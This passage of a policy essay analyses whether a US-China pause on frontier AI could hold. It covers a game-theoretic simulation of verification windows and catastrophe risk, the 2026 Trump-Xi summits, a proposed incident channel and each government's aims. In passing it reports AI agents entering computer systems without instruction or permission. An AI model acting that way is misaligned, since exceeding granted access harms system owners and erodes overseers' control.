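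The result also depends on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes its frozen models. But in the simulation, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches TED-AI first, at month 39.6. In this model, a follower's cheating is dangerous only if even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because the follower could use it for a cyberattack.

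How long the agreement can hold also depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. In the main example, the risk is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. In Gan's simulation, which also borrows from the AI Futures Project, a race carries an 80 percent risk, so the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

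So the date is not very reliable. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it appears in every variant that has a window, provided that compute keeps growing. Even when an agreement could hold, mutual racing is also stable in the model, as in a stag hunt.

### When one country slows down and the other races

In Gan's analysis, if only the leader slows down, rules that make its own AI safer can make the world as a whole more dangerous.

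One such rule slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. Another requires researchers to work with a model that is several months old, much like Amodei's waiting period. Without a follower, the ceiling would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and requiring older models would cut it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, the total risk is 80 percent with neither rule, 97 percent with the ceiling, and 87 percent with the older-model requirement.

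Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, which results in two dangerous programs instead of one. The follower also does safety research at only half the leader's rate. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of the total risk in the unrestricted race and 47 under the ceiling.

In the model, an early pause works much better than a late one, because both countries' AI is still less dangerous and the leader applies what it learns about safety to later stages. But the results depend heavily on whether the first country to reach TED-AI can end the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to block the rival program.

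| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Limits the risk in each month | 97% | 99% |
| Does research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Uses 5% of compute to improve AI and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

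If both countries finish, pausing alone hardly helps. A longer joint pause would help somewhat more, but even 24 months would leave a 79 percent risk. The same pause would leave a 7 percent risk if the first country to finish ends the danger.

These simulations are a reason to worry about safety rules that take effect only near the end of the race. They are less relevant to Amodei's plan, because he would combine a waiting period with chip controls that slow China down, and because the model's starting risk of catastrophe is much higher than many people accept.

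### Would a cap on chips stop the clock?

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks because compute keeps growing. If both countries froze their chip stocks when the pause began, the follower's catch-up time should stay at 12 months or slightly more, and the agreement could last as long as nothing else changed. Gan does not test this, and treats compute growth as fixed.

In practice, a freeze would have to cover research as well as chips. In the main example, compute grows fourfold a year. IFP thinks better algorithms may be making training at least ten times as efficient each year, while Scher and colleagues estimate a threefold gain. If a country secretly continued this research during a freeze on chips, it could do several times more with the same chips each year, and the window might shrink about as fast as before.

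A freeze would also be expensive, because companies use the same chips to serve customers. Plan A instead lets the number of chips grow and relies on audits to keep them out of secret programs. If the audits worked, they might slow a secret program considerably, because it could use only the chips that inspectors had missed. They would not help against a government that openly left the agreement.

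Washington could also lengthen the window by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to its initial catch-up time. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Protecting models and methods from theft could therefore help both a government that wants to stay ahead and one that wants a pause to last. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research would probably increase diffusion, but it would also make the two countries' work easier to check.

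### Bargaining now or later

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued about whether America's advantage in chips makes this a good time to negotiate. One suggested that China might accept a verified pause today because it is behind, but would use the pause to catch up unless the agreement also covered chip factories and chipmaking research. Another answered that this was a reason to hurry, since China's incentive to agree is stronger now than it will be in two years. A third thought the United States could stay ahead during a pause if it kept building chips.

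Gan's model gives some support to the case for reaching an agreement soon. The closer the follower comes in compute, the less time the leader has to respond, and an agreement between equals might be impossible to enforce without unacceptable sacrifices. The model gives less support to the case for continuing to build. If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the leader keeps its advantage in chips but still has less time to respond.

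The weaker country may refuse limits until it has caught up, as the Soviet Union did after 1946. Similarly, in Gan's model, if the leader would gain 60 percent of strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from pausing and more to gain from cheating, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.9. But a larger lead also gives the leader more time to respond, and Gan does not work out which effect is stronger.

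IFP wants the United States to negotiate with a longer lead. It estimates that tighter chip controls and better defenses against distillation could, in the best case, extend the American lead to more than two years. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, those measures may take effect too late. Lifland and colleagues also expect that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for building it, and perhaps the model itself.

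The best reason to wait is that verification may become cheaper. Suppose that while governments delay, the follower's compute rises to about 18 percent of the leader's, but the price of monitoring falls by half. By Gan's numbers, an agreement could then last until about month 18, almost as long as in the main example. If the price does not fall, the agreement could last only until month 2.5. Governments could reduce that risk by funding verification research now, whether or not they have decided to negotiate.

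## What Washington and Beijing have shown they want

Cheaper monitoring would help only if both governments want an agreement. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. Their public remarks are weak evidence of what they want, because a leader could promise to keep AI under human control whether he wants to win the race or fears it. What each government put in writing, whom it put in charge and what it was willing to give up are better evidence.

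### Three summits

After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced on May 19 that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. Analysts in the two countries drew different lessons from the summit. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the rivalry, while Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

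By September the Americans were making the concrete proposals. The weekend before the summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent and other US officials met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

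Trump and Xi then agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, though their governments described the deal differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "establish" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and will hold the next exchange by November. In the Chinese account, which Lonergan also quotes, they can "continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent misuse. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua was still calling it artificial intelligence in November.

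CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but reports no major breakthroughs. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi asked for coordination on safety and Trump spoke against global regulation. But Trump also said AI had harmful elements that people must manage carefully, and China's foreign ministry reported that he called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

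The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed on something more definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the agreement. In the first, humans must be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the second, neither country should start a major military operation unless a person takes part in the decision. The first version would cover a drone picking its own target, while the second might allow that if a person had ordered the operation.

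Xinhua's report on the meeting mentions neither version, only Xi's general call for human control. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched it.

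American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next president. Asia Society says this was mainly because the diplomats and White House officials who ran them had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models.

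### The November talks and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the governments held the round of talks they had promised for November. They had not announced a date by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, an article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the talks as due that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have treated it as the promised exchange. A delay of a few weeks would show little about what either government wants, but it would be a poor start if AI is moving as fast as some forecasters think.

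The incident channel is also mostly undefined. Bessent describes it as a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A message from Washington could help, but only if Chinese officials believed it. By sending one, Washington would also reveal that an American company had lost control of a capable system, and perhaps how. Washington might therefore wait until it was sure the incident would become public, and by then the warning would be much less useful.

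Some people in China want firmer rules for the channel. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October post from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. That last rule would go beyond anything Bessent has described in public. The post draws on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, but it does not state an official position.

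Bessent's list for the talks includes methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement included neither topic.

### Who would run the talks

Neither government has an agency that both understands frontier models and can make decisions about them. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

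Treasury Secretary Bessent has a leading role in Washington because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, but his department has few people who work on AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing models but cannot order a company to do anything. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days in the job for having worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results while the government implemented a new executive order.

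China has the same problem. At least seven ministries and agencies share responsibility for the subject, and no body is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also describes this gap in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao would start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, a small step that the channel needs in order to operate.

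Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and to begin with dangers both governments already recognize, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The governments discuss loss of control, the subject that matters most to supporters of a pause, only in Asia Society's most optimistic scenario. That discussion may therefore come after the time when some forecasters expect AI to be doing much of AI research.

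Cooperation might be easier to begin on nuclear, biological and radiological misuse than on hacking, where each government suspects the other. China's safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as dangers. US nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so at least one government has experts who know how to run such tests. Neither side wants the means for such misuse to spread to third parties. But the two governments could agree on all of this and still race to superintelligence.

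### What they have agreed, and what Miami may add

Lonergan regards the September measures as confidence-building, because they are voluntary and have no means of enforcement or verification. They would not slow AI development in either country. Judged by what each measure requires a government to do, the record looks like this:

| Measure | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
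| Human control over nuclear launch decisions | Statement | Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024 |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Statement | Announced by Bessent; Xinhua's summit report omits it |
| AI dialogue | Working procedure | One exchange in September; November round unconfirmed |
| Incident channel | Working procedure | Agreed, without public rules or staff |
| Limits on training runs, chips or models | Binding limit | None agreed |

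A statement can still be useful. If both armies write human approval into their orders and training, an accident is less likely to start a war. But a government could make every promise in the table without slowing its AI development at all. Vladimir Putin acknowledged the limits of such documents after signing a peace declaration with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, saying that it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

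Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably dominate. The two countries still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the two sides may start with easier subjects, such as farm goods, to build trust before they tackle AI and chips.

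Nothing so far suggests that Washington and Beijing will agree on limits in Miami. More realistic signs of progress would be a date for the next talks, named officials to run the incident channel, or Chinese confirmation of the military understanding.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Part of the case for racing rests on the belief that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. Some evidence supports this. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan notes. The heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have both discussed AGI in public, according to Xiao, and their companies build models close to the American frontier.

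But a company can want AGI without its government organizing a national effort to build it. The phrase about commanding heights could equally describe better factories, robots and chips. Most of the Chinese government's visible effort goes into using AI. Its AI Plus plan, issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Xiao, in the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), lists the ability to turn research into applications first among China's strengths, with examples from manufacturing, health care and transport.

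China's behavior over chips is harder to dismiss as rhetoric. Trump allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than Huawei can make in quantity, yet Bessent reports "a paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and badly wanted to get there first, would probably take every good chip it could. Beijing seems willing to accept somewhat slower AI progress now to depend less on the United States later.

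A less reassuring explanation is that China may be preparing for a longer race, in which a reliable supply of its own chips matters more than a few extra months of progress. Its companies also had less need for the H200 because they were renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad until the November rule. The shortage of orders is good evidence against an all-out sprint, but weak evidence about what Beijing would do if it came to believe superintelligence was near.

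Applying AI and racing to build better AI also overlap, because a more capable model can improve both factories and research, and the profits can fund the next model. The two aims would still lead a government to want different agreements. If Beijing mainly wants to use AI, a cap on the largest training runs would do it little harm as long as the permitted models kept improving its economy, while a freeze on chips would hurt it much more. Negotiators could learn something about Beijing's aims by seeing which of these it resisted.

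### How seriously China takes the danger

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety, calling for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, found that the number of frontier safety papers published there each month rose about 60 percent from June 2025 to April 2026.

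The growing research makes it more likely that Chinese officials can find competent advisers, but it does not show that they will take the advice. The rise may also partly reflect growth in AI research as a whole, and publishing research on dangerous models does not prevent anyone from training them.

Lonergan observes that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. This makes its interest in controlling AI more believable. The same interest could lead it to build very powerful AI that obeys the party, which many Americans fear.

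Skeptics, including Dodge and Hochberg, argue that China is calling for cooperation to slow the United States while China catches up. If so, Beijing would probably press for specific limits on American companies. Yet Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had published no clear agenda or objectives for the dialogue and had let the United States propose many of the topics. His account deserves some weight because it is an awkward admission from a scholar at a leading Chinese university who also writes for state media.

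It counts against the idea that the talks are a carefully planned trap, but it also gives little support to the view that China is ready to stop and is only waiting for an American offer. The simplest explanation may be that Beijing has not yet decided how much it wants from an agreement on frontier AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been more active in building its own international organization. The World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai in July, has 29 founding members, not including the United States, Britain or the European Union. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at the July conference. China has also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

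Xiao presents the organization as part of an effort to share AI as a public good. Some people in Washington see it as a bid for influence and a response to Pax Silica, an American initiative to strengthen the supply chain for AI data centers. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a poor country may benefit from Chinese training and cheap models and then side with China when governments set technical standards.

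China's defenders can answer that the United States leaves it few alternatives. Trump officials reject global governance of AI, while China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role. But an organization without the United States cannot set a limit on frontier AI. Such an organization could become useful later if Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit. They would need other countries to let inspectors into data centers, and some of those countries may trust China more than the United States.

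### What the United States is pursuing

The Trump administration is much clearer about wanting to win. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that new guardrails might endanger American leadership, even as he agreed to the incident channel. Bessent calls an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

Washington also tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. Xiao had warned that new sanctions just before a dialogue would make it harder for technical experts to cooperate. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, according to Ng. But the restrictions may have made detailed talks harder.

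At home, the administration takes some dangers more seriously than Trump's talk of a hoax suggests. The June 2026 executive order set up a classified process to test whether new models are dangerously good at cyberattacks. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The government also used export rules that month to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, because adversaries might get around the model's safeguards.

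These measures concern hacking and misuse far more than loss of control. They are also compatible with a desire to win, since an American agency that studies a powerful model before release can learn to use it as well as defend against it. The administration will restrict a company when it sees a threat to national security, but it has not shown the same willingness to slow the whole industry.

Washington's main agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. The companies signed it on September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. The audits could eventually give inspectors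 useful records. For now, a company can drop out without breaking the law, and the accord doesn't limit how powerful models may become.

According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators believed that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. It did tighten them in November. But the incident channel fits poorly with a plan to trap China, because the United States might well have to send the first alerts. Its companies run the most capable models, and OpenAI's have already entered systems without permission. An American government that only wanted an advantage would have little reason to warn its rival early about such failures.

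### Pressure from Congress

The administration may soon face more pressure to restrain AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Strong AI legislation is now much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development (Reason, 2026). Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

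A Congress that regulates American companies might be no friendlier to China. The same members could vote for both mandatory testing at home and tighter export controls. Amodei wants roughly this combination, and Beijing has the same reasons to distrust it whether it comes from him or from Congress.

Congress also affects how long an American promise would last. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is difficult to get on any subject. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. Chinese negotiators have already seen one AI dialogue end with a change of president, so they have good reason to ask whether they are being offered a treaty or a less formal agreement.
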